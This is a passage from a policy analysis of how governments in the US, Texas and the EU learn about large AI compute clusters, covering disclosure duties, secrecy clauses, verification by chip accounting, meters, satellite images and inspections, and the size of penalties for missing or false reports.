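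The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid under federal oversight, also sent utilities and grid operators an alert about large loads in September 2025, with questions they had to answer. The questions concerned grid practices, so the answers can help it understand how computing loads affect the grid but do not provide a register of clusters.

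The bill from Representatives Barragán and Beyer would require data centers of 50 MW or more nationwide to report. If the threshold refers to the whole site's demand, a 50 MW site would have about 36 to 42 MW for computing equipment, enough for 20,000 to 23,000 GB200s. Together, those chips can perform slightly more than 10^20 8-bit operations per second, so the bill's threshold would nearly match the strict reading of the 2023 rule, at least for that generation of chips. The Data Center Oversight Act (H.R. 10950) followed in October 2026. Neither bill has become law.

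### Clusters that make their own power

All the duties that depend on a grid connection miss data centers that run without one. Early in 2026, Cleanview counted 46 planned US data centers, with a combined capacity of 56 GW, whose developers intended to generate power on site. That was about 30% of all planned capacity. Some of these projects will never be built, like many of the requests in ERCOT's queue, but the share is too large for an overseer to ignore. Colossus 2, one of the world's largest clusters, started without utility power.

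"On-site generation" covers several arrangements, and Texas treats them differently.

| How the data center gets its power | What Texas learns |
|---|---|
| Entirely from the grid, above 75 MW | The disclosures under Senate Bill 6 and, for new projects, the audit answers |
| From the grid and its own generators | Usually the same, because the customer still asks for a connection |
| From an existing power plant next door | A notice from the plant's owner, followed by a state review |
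| From its own generators, with no grid connection | Possibly a registration with the commission |

It is somewhat unclear whether Senate Bill 6's standards apply to the second arrangement. Suppose a site needs 500 MW, generates 450 MW with its own turbines and wants 50 MW from the grid. One passage of the bill applies the standards where the "total load at a single site" exceeds the threshold, which would include this site. Another describes a large load customer as one whose requested connection exceeds the threshold, which might not. The American Public Power Association notes that ERCOT's new study process does provide for customers that supply some or all of their own power, and the audit includes questions about projects' generators.

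For the third arrangement, Senate Bill 6 requires the power plant's owner to notify ERCOT before a new large load shares the plant's connection, if the plant was registered as a stand-alone generator on September 1, 2025. Once ERCOT has all the information it needs, it has 120 days to study the plan. The commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or impose conditions, and the plan counts as approved if the commission misses that deadline. The commission has to post its decision online, without confidential details, so outsiders may learn about a project from it.

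The commission has used this kind of review for an AI data center beside a wind farm, and its final order could become a model for similar sites (Wilden 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). The data center must cut its power use quickly when the grid is in trouble. The notice requirement does not apply if the plant's registration already included a large customer on the same site when the plant started up, or if the customer's parent company owned most of the plant by January 1, 2025. It also does not cover a plant that a developer builds today for its own cluster, because that plant is not an existing stand-alone generator.

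A site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process. The American Public Power Association says it might still have to register with the commission. The state's surveys, which ask about on-site power, also formally apply to it, but the people running them may not have its address. Its turbines would normally need an air permit, so an overseer would be relying on records that outsiders already use.

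Reports of energy use can cover a site that generates most of its own power if the operator has to count electricity from every source, as the EU requires. If a law counted only electricity bought from a utility, the operator could report almost nothing. The New Jersey and Pennsylvania reports are therefore useful for overseeing AI only to the extent that they include power the operator generates itself.

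Developers answer Texas's audit because the state can refuse to connect them to the grid. This is the state's strongest tool, but it could also widen the gap in disclosure. The audit delayed new connections for months, and a developer that can get turbines may decide that building its own power plant is quicker than waiting. The companies best placed to do that are those with the most money and the greatest hurry, including most of the companies that build frontier clusters for themselves.

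## Who may read the reports

A declaration helps only the people who may read it, and under the existing rules those are mostly officials responsible for something other than tracking AI clusters. For example, a federal official who wanted to track the clusters could not simply read what developers report to Texas.

| Filing | Who may read an individual report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
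| US survey of 2024 and the proposed quarterly reports | The Commerce Department | Nothing, unless the President decides otherwise |
| EU database | The European Commission, and each member state for sites on its own territory | Totals and averages, plus a label for each site from August 2027 |
| Texas connection requests | The utility, the utility commission and ERCOT | Totals for the queue |

The Defense Production Act protects information that the President considers confidential or that a company asks the government to keep confidential. Officials may not disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks this rule risks up to a year in prison. According to its Federal Register notice, BIS extended this protection to everything companies submitted, so they would not have had to ask for it.

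National defense is the only ground for release, so a researcher could not obtain the reports by arguing that the public has an interest in knowing where the largest clusters are. BIS publishes combined results from some of its industry surveys. But it expected at most 15 companies to exceed the AI thresholds, and a total for so few companies can reveal how much capacity individual companies have. If two of them owned nearly all the capacity, each could subtract its own share from the total to estimate the other's.

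### How the secrecy clause entered EU law

The EU regulation has a similar rule. In the first version, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), dated December 11, 2023, the European Commission planned to publish the data only "in aggregated form", but the draft did not rule out that a journalist could request the figures for a single data center under freedom of information law.

Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted to prevent that. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) revealed that in early 2024 both proposed an identical new article making all information on individual data centers confidential. The Commission added it almost word for word to the final text that March. Article 5 requires officials to treat every figure for an individual data center as confidential information affecting commercial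 interests. It also cites the exceptions in two EU access laws that officials would need to refuse a request.

*The EU Data Centre Regulation*, an analysis by the British barristers' group Landmark Chambers, quotes at length the reasons Microsoft gave in its consultation response. It said competitors could use figures on energy and data traffic to see where demand was strongest and invest there. Attackers who knew a data center's total bandwidth could work out how much traffic they needed to overwhelm it. Microsoft also worried about discreet sites that hold government data.

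The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is only partly true, because not publishing figures is very different from forbidding officials to release them on request. An unnamed EU official said the Commission had received many comments on the topic and adopted a text reflecting them. Microsoft replied that it supported greater transparency and was taking steps toward it, while protecting confidential business information.

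Lobbying may not fully explain the clause. Landmark Chambers points out that the Commission received more than a hundred submissions and rejected other changes that Microsoft and DigitalEurope wanted. But the barristers could not find a detailed justification for the clause. The regulation's introduction states only that individual figures must stay confidential because the directive protects trade secrets and calls for a public database of aggregated data. That protection does not make every figure a trade secret. According to the same introduction, operators are also supposed to publish their own figures, so the clause stops officials from releasing the same numbers.

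### The legal challenge

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. The convention lets authorities withhold commercial information, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and consider the public interest. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010, in case C-266/09, that authorities must weigh the interests for and against disclosure separately for each request. The committee that oversees the convention has found Slovakia in breach because its nuclear regulator had declared whole categories of information secret. Landmark Chambers thinks the EU clause is inconsistent with both decisions.

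In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they had to keep the figures confidential. On May 19, 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, demanding that the Commission delete "Microsoft's amendment". *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that the MEPs argued the email failed to balance commercial confidentiality against the public interest. The Commission was revising the regulation at the time and had signaled that it would keep the clause largely intact.

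Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch nonprofit newsroom, spent a year trying to get the data. For *Data Centre Silence* (2026), its reporters requested the full set of figures in all 27 member states and a sample from the Commission. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the newsroom filed a complaint with the Aarhus committee in September 2026, and that the committee was due to decide in November whether to admit the complaint. The committee can find that the EU has breached the convention, but it cannot strike down the clause.

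Even a successful complaint would give an AI overseer only part of the information it needs. The convention covers environmental information, which clearly includes energy and water use and probably includes installed IT power. The number and type of chips would be harder to classify as environmental information. If the EU added a question about chips to its form, it could probably keep the answers confidential without raising the same legal problem.

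### What the 2026 label would publish

The Commission's main concession to openness is an electronic label for each reporting data center. The European Parliament and the member states had two months, until about November 21, to examine the September rules, unless either asked for more time. If neither objects, the rules take effect 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal, and the database is to issue the first labels by August 15, 2027.

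The annexes to the European Commission's March draft list what a label would show:

- the data center's name, type and operator
- its region, size category and opening month
- grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency
- the share of its energy from renewable sources
- whether it can help stabilize the grid and whether it is ready to supply waste heat.

The July revision added nuclear power as a separate item, according to Linklaters. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* confirms that the adopted version includes location, size category and both grades.

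The label leaves out total energy use, total water use and installed IT power. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), the March draft of the rules, everything operators report stays confidential except what appears on the label, and only in that form. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that efficiency ratios conceal more than they reveal. This objection is largely right for AI oversight, because a small data center and a huge one can have the same grade. The top size category starts at 10 MW, so a 12 MW site would be in the same category as Meta's 150 MW cluster.

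The energy grade's one modest use is to help outsiders estimate how much of a site's power goes to its computing equipment. The grade depends on the ratio of the site's total energy use to that of its computing equipment, and a B means a ratio between 1.15 and 1.25. If an outsider estimated a site's average power draw at 180 MW and its label showed a B, the computing equipment would be using about 144 to 157 MW.

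The labels may be more useful together than individually. They would form a public list of the data centers that have reported, with their names and regions. Journalists and researchers could compare this list with satellite images and commercial directories and point out missing data centers, which would help the EU build the complete list it lacks.

Publishing grades also gives operators a reason to misreport their figures. Linklaters expects lenders and public buyers to use the label, and the Commission plans to introduce minimum performance rules in 2027, according to Euronews' *EU moves to curb data centre energy and water use* (2026). An operator could improve its energy grade by overstating how much energy its computing equipment uses, one of the figures an AI overseer would most want to be accurate.

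### State records and nondisclosure agreements

Texas publishes only totals for its queue, except for its decisions on large loads that share an existing power plant's connection. Pennsylvania wants utilities to keep some information on requests public. It is unclear how much of what developers disclose in Governor Abbott's audit will become public. Under the Texas public records law, a company can object to the release of its information, and the state attorney general decides. This process is closer than the EU's clause to the case-by-case weighing that the Aarhus Convention requires.

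Local officials often learn about a cluster before any state or federal agency does, because the developer needs land, water, zoning approval and sometimes a tax break. But many developers first ask them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The officials then know the project only by a code name, or know the company but aren't allowed to name it. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, most of the local governments that have or expect data centers appear to have signed such agreements.

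An ordinary commercial reason for this is that a landowner who learns the buyer is Google or Amazon will ask for more money. That reason disappears once the developer has bought the land, but an agreement can last much longer.

The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went as far as suing a newspaper in 2021 to avoid releasing how much water Google's data centers used there, arguing that the amount was a trade secret. The city settled in December 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Google has since published water use for its data centers by location, which suggests that the figures had little value as a trade secret.

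Nondisclosure agreements could also undermine a reporting duty. A county official who noticed a cluster missing from the federal list might think their agreement forbade reporting it. A reporting law should therefore state that no private contract can stop an official, utility or landlord from giving information to the authority. This would also free colocation operators in the EU from similar clauses in their customers' contracts.

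### Testing the arguments for secrecy

Microsoft's point about competitors makes some sense for a cloud data center that serves nearby customers, since its energy use reflects local demand. The point is weaker for a self-built training cluster, because a company usually chooses the site for its power supply and land. Meta and SpaceX have both published chip counts and power figures for their own clusters without apparent harm. However, Meta chose which cluster to describe, and SpaceX disclosed its figures to sell shares. A rival would gain more from knowing which chips a company had ordered for next year, so there is a good case for keeping expansion plans confidential.

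Keeping power figures secret protects little at the large American sites that outsiders have already found, because anyone can read Epoch AI's estimates for free. Companies have more to lose from disclosing information about their chips.

The security argument is stronger for some details than for others. In 2021 a Texas man pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia, so the threat is real. But a large data center is difficult to hide, and floor plans would help an attacker far more than a register entry confirming that the building exists. The US government publishes the location, owner and capacity of individual power plants, which are also attractive targets. Microsoft's most specific worry was about bandwidth, a figure the Commission would stop collecting under its March draft. Landmark Chambers notes that the Commission justified the clause on commercial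 grounds and did not rely on the convention's exception for public security.

People close to the Commission gave Schmidt and Joyner another reason for secrecy: operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. Operators do seem to care about confidentiality, which DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) describes as one of the most notable difficulties with the reporting rules. But only about a third of data centers reported in the first round, when operators had full confidentiality. Perhaps even fewer would have reported without it, but it wasn't enough. The Texas audit suggests that the threat of losing a place in the queue works better.

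### What openness would add

Outsiders have corrected figures that were wrong or out of date, such as the regulator's turbine count at Southaven and Elon Musk's claim that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. They could check these figures only because each was public and referred to a particular site.

The EU's public totals allow much weaker checks. According to Stanciuc, the totals show electricity use of 20.7 terawatt-hours in 2025. CircleID reports that the Commission estimates EU data centers used 68 terawatt-hours in 2024. Anyone can work out from these figures that the database covers only about 30% of consumption, but not which data centers are missing. Stanciuc also reports that the totals rose in a single year by 26% for electricity and 52% for water. Without individual figures, outsiders can't easily tell how much of this was real growth and how much came from operators filing for the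 first time.

The Commission's consultants found many mistakes in the confidential filings, so some errors can be caught without publication. But a plausible false report could pass their tests. If the reports were public, someone who lives nearby or studies satellite images might notice that a building has far too much cooling for its reported power.

There is less evidence that openness increases public trust. Stanciuc describes growing local opposition to data centers across Europe, but people also object to higher energy bills, noise and water use, and publishing figures will not solve those problems. The example of The Dalles suggests a more limited benefit, which is that a city can avoid a lawsuit over hiding an awkward number by releasing it promptly.

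### Three levels of access

These arguments apply to different facts, so a single rule for the whole filing makes little sense. The US already publishes the location and capacity of power plants but withholds what unregulated plants pay for fuel. A similar design for AI clusters could have three levels of access.

| Level | Who may read it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Existence, location, owner, operator and opening date |
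| Regulatory | The AI authority and other agencies named in the law | Computing capacity, chip types and numbers, IT power, energy use, main users and planned expansions |
| Restricted | A small number of staff with security clearance | Floor plans, network layout, security measures and detailed records of use |

The public level would have to name the parent company, because readers would learn very little from the name of an unknown subsidiary. It should list a planned cluster only once construction has started or the plan has appeared in a public permit, so that the developer can buy the land quietly. An owner with an unusual security problem could ask the authority to withhold the location. The authority would decide each request on its merits and set a date to review the decision, which would avoid the main legal weakness of the EU clause.

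If all capacity figures stayed at the regulatory level, outsiders could not check them. One compromise would be to publish IT power in broad bands, such as 100 to 200 MW and 200 to 400 MW. An estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 in either direction already covers about a twofold range, so a band of that width would tell competitors little they could not learn from Epoch AI. Outsiders could still notice if an operator entered 150 kW instead of 150 MW. The band would reveal something new about a cluster that outsiders had not found, but so would the rest of the public entry.

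The law should name the agencies that may share the data and the purposes for which they may use it. A Texas grid operator could then compare a cluster's declared power with its connection request, and the AI authority could see the request. Otherwise, each agency might hold one part of the record and have no right to read the others. The EU has this problem across borders, since a German official can read German filings but not filings for the same company's data centers in France.

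The restricted level should be small, partly because a database of floor plans and network designs would attract hackers. The authority may not need to collect most of these documents, because its inspectors could read them at the company's premises and keep only a record of what they checked.

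## Checking reports and penalizing missing or false ones

A declaration can be incomplete or incorrect, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking for each as a separate part of verification. Under its definition, undeclared use of AI chips can occur at a known data center as well as at a hidden one.

A government can check companies on its own territory more easily than states can check each other when they might be determined to cheat, because it can demand records, question employees under oath and send inspectors.

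| Check | Cluster never reported | Cluster reported wrongly | Where the check weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Show that an owner has more chips than it declared, but not where they are | Expose a low chip count | Resold chips, and chips a company designs for itself |
| Electricity meters | Show a large load that nobody has explained | Expose a power figure that is too low | On-site generation, and sites of about 10 MW or less |
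| Satellite images | Can reveal a likely data center | Test the power figure roughly, but not the chips | Sites below about 10 MW |
| Inspections | Little help without an address | Settle the number and type of chips | Cost, if there are many small sites |
| Whistleblowers | Can reveal the cluster and its location | Can expose any false figure they know about | Small sites with few employees |

### Sales records and meters

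Scher and Thiergart expect that keeping track of chips will be a more reliable way to find what a company has left out of its report than searching for secret data centers. One reason is that they expect developers to get better at training a single model across many smaller sites, each of which could look ordinary.

Suppose a company declared 100,000 chips at the end of last year. Since then, sellers have reported shipping it another 60,000, and the company says it sold or scrapped 5,000. It should now have 155,000, so if its declarations add up to 140,000, it has 15,000 to explain. The missing chips might still be in crates, or a seller might have counted an order too early. They might also be in a cluster that the company didn't have to declare, since 15,000 GB200s are well under the 2023 trigger at 16 bits.

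This kind of accounting needs a reliable initial count of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI estimates that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify the owners of many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they could form roughly ten clusters at the 2023 trigger. Public evidence therefore can't rule out a large undeclared cluster, though a government with the sellers' records could trace more of the chips.

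A meter reading can prove that a declared power figure is too low. If a site draws a steady 150 MW, its computing equipment is using at least 107 MW, even if overhead is at the high end of the usual range. A declaration of 100 MW of installed IT power must be wrong or out of date. A low reading proves much less, because the owner may have installed chips that it isn't using yet.

To look for undeclared clusters, officials could ask utilities for a list of their largest customers and find out what each one does. This is manageable at 100 MW. It is harder at 10 MW, where an AI cluster's steady demand looks much like that of a paper mill, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A site that makes all its own power has no utility meter, so officials would need to check fuel deliveries or air permits.

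### Inspectors and employees

Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which inspectors count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras so that nobody can remove any unnoticed. Nvidia sells GB200s in racks of 72, so a cluster the size of Meta's would fill about 1,150 racks. Inspectors could count the racks on foot and open only a random sample. If 5% of the racks held chips other than those the owner declared, a sample of 60 would include at least one such rack about 95% of the time. Inspectors could also follow the network cables to find out which buildings work together as one cluster.

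Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, and sensors that record power use. Engineers have yet to build many of these or test them against someone trying to defeat them. A rule that requires reporting only of location, chips and power doesn't need them. If a rule also required reporting of how much of a cluster's work was training, as MIRI wanted, the authority would for now depend largely on the owner's logs and interviews with staff.

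Employees can expose missing or false reports. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues say these methods are simple and have precedents, but are less sure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An ordinary employee also cannot know what the company declared. If the authority published a list of declared clusters, a network engineer could check whether their workplace was on it.

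### How small a cluster can be before outsiders miss it

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how a data center's appearance changes as it gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
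| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is conspicuous. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter container.

The 10 MW limit comes mainly from one test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Searching a whole country is also harder than recognizing known examples, because of false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large buildings, officials would have 1,000 false leads to check. By one estimate that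 Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the whole world has only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW.

For now, a 10 MW limit is low enough, because a GB200 cluster would need 18 MW to meet even the strictest reading of the 2023 trigger. But if a government cut the trigger to one twenty-fifth of its current level to keep up with better algorithms, a cluster of less than 3 MW could reach it at 16-bit precision. Images would then do little to reveal unreported clusters, and the authority would depend mostly on sales records and employees.

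These sizes also assume that nobody is trying to hide the cluster. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the top of that range difficult to conceal. Hiding a cluster would probably be harder for a company than for a state, because a company does not control its lenders, auditors and suppliers.

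### Testing a declared figure against an image

Images are more useful once an owner has declared a site. Suppose analysts estimate from the cooling equipment in an image that a site has 180 MW of installed IT power, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The true figure should then be between 120 and 270 MW. If the owner declared 100 MW, the authority should ask about it, but the image would give no reason to question a declaration of 130 MW.

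The authority should not treat a declaration below the estimated range as proof of a false report. If the range contains the true value only 80% of the time, as with Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, and errors are equally common in both directions, about one honest owner in ten will seem to have declared too little. The owner may have built cooling for 180 MW but installed only 100 MW of equipment so far, or the declaration may be a few months older than the image used for the estimate. Invoices and meter readings would often settle the matter without a visit.

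A declaration can also pass the test and still be badly wrong. If the site has 270 MW and the analysts' estimate of 180 MW is as low as their margin allows, a declaration of 120 MW would pass, although it is less than half the true figure. In general, if the estimate can be off by a factor of *f*, a declaration can be as low as 1/*f*² of the true figure and still pass. That is 44% for a factor of 1.5 and 69% for 1.2, so more accurate estimates would make the test much stricter.

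An owner could report a cluster's power correctly but submit a false chip list. Reporting H100s instead of GB200s could halve the cluster's declared capacity without any visible sign, and the authority would need an inspector or the sales records to find out.

### What aircraft found when they checked methane reports

Researchers have compared official figures with independent measurements on a large scale in the US oil and gas industry. Companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate much of the industry's methane emissions by counting equipment and multiplying by standard leak rates, while aircraft can measure the methane directly.

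Evan Sherwin and colleagues published the best-known comparison of measured methane emissions with the EPA's figures in *Nature* in 2024. They combined ground data with 986,238 aerial measurements from six regions that produce about half of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its natural gas, according to WMHT's *Oil and gas companies emit more climate-warming methane than EPA reports* (2024). About 3% of the gas escaped, compared with 1% in the EPA's figures, and 1% or less of the sites caused more than half of the emissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Methane emissions from energy industry are triple what government thinks, study finds* (2024). The team later corrected the paper and released *Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'*, so the original figures are best treated as approximate.

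A later survey also found much more methane than the EPA reports. For *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) flew a measuring instrument at about 12 kilometers over regions with 70% of onshore production, making more than 30 flights between June and October 2023. They estimated that the industry lost 1.6% of the gas it produced, about five times the EPA's figure. That implies an EPA figure of about 0.3%, well below the 1% in Sherwin's comparison. The two studies evidently used different baselines, so neither "three times" nor "five times" is a precise measure of the error in official figures.

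Regional totals can't show how well anyone checked a particular site. *The Efficacy of Methane Leak Detection and Repair (LDAR) Programs in Practice* (Wilde, Tyner and Johnson, 2025) compared the leak inspections that British Columbia requires with independent aerial surveys of the same sites. The aerial surveys found 12 times as much methane, and still four times as much excluding possible engine exhaust and deliberate venting, which the required inspections do not cover. Honest inspectors could produce that result if their cameras missed most of the leaks.

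*Methane Venting at Cold Heavy Oil Production with Sand (CHOPS) Facilities* reports significant underreporting in Saskatchewan. The researchers surveyed 962 well sites and included 135 that were shut in, because supposedly idle wells may still leak. Similarly, an AI authority could occasionally check data centers whose owners say they have no reportable cluster.

Reporting thresholds explain part of the methane gap. US oil and gas facilities have to report only if their yearly emissions exceed the equivalent of 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide. In 2023, the reports for one California county included 53 tons of methane vented from the tops of oil wells, according to *Quantifying Methane Emissions from Oil Fields in the Central Valley of CA*. A single well leaking 6 kilograms an hour emits that much in a year, and the researchers measured a well leaking at about that rate.

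An AI company knows how many chips it bought, whereas an oil company may not know how much gas is escaping through a faulty valve, so the methane results don't imply that AI companies will declare only a third of their computing power. Leaks also come and go. *Duration of super-emitting oil and gas methane sources* (2026) describes an 18-day aerial survey of New Mexico that found more than 500 very large sources but detected only 300 of them on more than one day. A cluster usually stays in its building for years, so an analyst who misses it in one image can look again. However, the aircraft measured methane directly, while images of a data center show only the equipment that cools the chips.

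The methane studies show that reports can all be wrong in the same direction when everyone uses the same method. If a rule required owners to calculate capacity from an outdated table of chip speeds, every owner could follow it honestly and the national total would still be too low. Comparing the reports with each other would not reveal the error.

### Correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards

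The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Under its standard agreement, a country declares its material, and inspectors count and weigh it, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They aim to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For unused material that could go straight into a weapon, they aim to detect the loss within about a month.

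Until 1991, inspectors concentrated on declared material and missed a large secret enrichment program in Iraq, part of which was at a site where they were inspecting other buildings. They discovered the program after the Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary second agreement. Countries that accept it must declare more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

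In North Korea, checking whether a declaration was correct raised doubts about whether it was complete. The country declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples pointed to several operations, which suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it declared. Satellite images also showed two places that looked like undeclared waste stores. The IAEA asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused, and the agency's board found the country in breach of its agreement.

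Completeness is still harder to establish. In the early 2020s, more than 130 countries had both agreements in force. Each year, the IAEA could conclude for only a little over 70 of them that it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

Sastry and colleagues, who compare computing power to uranium in an appendix, argue that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. That is fair for the number of chips at a known site. Counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium dissolved in the pipes of a processing plant. A frontier cluster also fills whole buildings, while 8 kilograms of plutonium takes up less than half a liter.

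Nuclear inspectors have the advantage in other ways. Nuclear work leaves traces that they can find years later. An empty server hall doesn't show how many chips it held or what they computed, so an authority that misses a cluster while it is running may never learn what its owner trained there. Companies also have many ordinary reasons to own AI chips, while a secret stock of enriched uranium is suspicious in itself.

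A company can't refuse its own government's inspectors nearly as easily as a government can refuse the IAEA's. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as in nuclear nonproliferation. A reporting law could make refusal itself an offense, so the authority could punish it without proving what was inside the building.

### What a missing or false report costs

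Sherwin told the Los Angeles Times that leak rates around Denver were very low because local rules were strictly enforced. Most existing penalties for failing to report a large cluster would be too small to have a similar effect.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Willful failure to comply |
| Germany's Energy Efficiency Act | €100,000, or less for some breaches | Breaches of the act's duties |
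| Texas connection audit | Loss of the project's place in Batch Zero | No response, or materially false information |
| S. 4213 (proposed) | $20,000 a day | Negligent failure to report energy or water use |
| H.R. 10950 (proposed) | $1 million a day | Missing, incomplete or misleading reports |

Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, or about $41 million a day. At that rate, the largest fine under the Defense Production Act equals about 20 seconds of rent, and the German maximum equals about four minutes.

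The threat of prison probably matters more to executives than the $10,000. Anyone who knowingly lies in a filing could also face up to five years in prison under the general US law against false statements to the government. But prosecutors would have to prove intent, and xAI would have had a reasonable defense for not reporting Colossus 1 in 2024 because the 2023 trigger didn't specify a number format.

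S. 4213, a Senate bill introduced in March 2026, would require less proof. According to its text on GovInfo, federal officials would have to fine operators that negligently fail to report, and states with their own reporting programs could set their own fines. The federal fine would rise with inflation every three years, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4213* (2026), but for a company of SpaceX's size, $20,000 equals about 40 seconds of rent.

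The fine in the House bill, H.R. 10950, would be 50 times higher. The bill would allow fines for missing, incomplete or misleading reports, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). The total would depend heavily on when the daily fine starts. If it ran from the missed deadline, the fine for a cluster that went unreported for a year could reach $365 million. If it ran only from an official warning, an owner who filed the next day would pay almost nothing. Even $365 million might not deter every owner. One who saw a 20% chance of being caught after a year would face an expected fine of $73 million, which is less than two days of Anthropic's rent.

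The Energy Information Administration would run the reporting system under H.R. 10950, and its mandatory surveys already carry civil fines of more than $10,000 a day. Senator Warren's office (2026) said in April that the agency planned a mandatory survey of data centers after its voluntary pilots, which were due to finish by September 30. The pilots ask each company about at least one of its data centers, so a company can answer fully and still leave out its largest cluster.

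The EU leaves penalties to its member states, which must make them effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Member states had until October 2025, about a year after the first filings were due, to write most of the revised directive into national law, so some may have had no suitable fine to impose in the first round. Officials also can't fine an operator they don't know exists. Germany had a fine in place and one of the highest reporting rates, but its separate national system may explain the high rate just as well as the fine.

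Texas's penalty works differently because nobody has to go to court or calculate a fine, and the delay costs more for larger projects. But it works only on developers that are waiting for a connection.

An authority should punish honest mistakes less than concealment. The EU filings contained many apparent unit errors. An operator that expects a fine of $1 million a day for admitting such an error might keep quiet. The data would be more accurate if owners faced a lower penalty, or none, for errors they correct before anyone asks.

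Large fines could also help the authority find missing clusters by funding rewards for whistleblowers. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. On the same terms, an employee who revealed a cluster left unreported for a year could receive at least $36 million from the maximum fine under H.R. 10950. The same share of the Defense Production Act's maximum fine would be $1,000 to $3,000, and few people would risk their job for that.

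## Writing a reporting rule and testing it on an example

Even a fine of $1 million a day achieves little if a company can plausibly argue that it never had to report, as xAI could have done with Colossus 1 in 2024. Drafters of a new rule should therefore start by defining what triggers the duty to report and the unit used to measure it.

### Operations, chips or megawatts

Operations per second come closest to what an overseer cares about, because they determine how quickly the owner could train a large model. But outsiders cannot measure them, and the drafter has to choose a number format for the rule.

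Chips are easier to count, and an inspector can compare the number with invoices. But the same number of chips does more work with every generation, and the rule also has to define "chip". Crusoe (2025), the company building OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, announced that each building would operate up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, so this literally means up to 3.6 million chips per building. Epoch AI notes that companies usually mean 50,000 individual chips when they write this. Nvidia also uses "GB200" for a module that contains two of these chips.

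Power in megawatts is the easiest measure to check, because utilities can meter it and analysts can estimate cooling from images. But ordinary data centers use power too, and each megawatt supports more computing every year.

The table converts the US, Texas and EU triggers into numbers of H100s and Rubins, Nvidia's current chip. Systems with Rubin chips brought in $20 billion in a single quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia lists 40,000 Rubins for a 100 MW installation, and together they can perform 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. It is unclear whether the 100 MW includes cooling, so most of the Rubin figures in the table are ranges.

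| Trigger | H100s needed | Their IT power | Rubins needed | Their IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023: 10^20 operations per second, at 16 bits | 101,000 | 129 MW | 25,000 | 45–63 MW |
| Texas: 75 MW of site demand | 42,000–49,000 | 54–63 MW | 21,000–30,000 | 54–63 MW |
| EU: 500 kW of IT power | About 400 | 0.5 MW | 200–280 | 0.5 MW |

With H100s, the US trigger required about twice as much power as the Texas one. With Rubins, the two are roughly the same.

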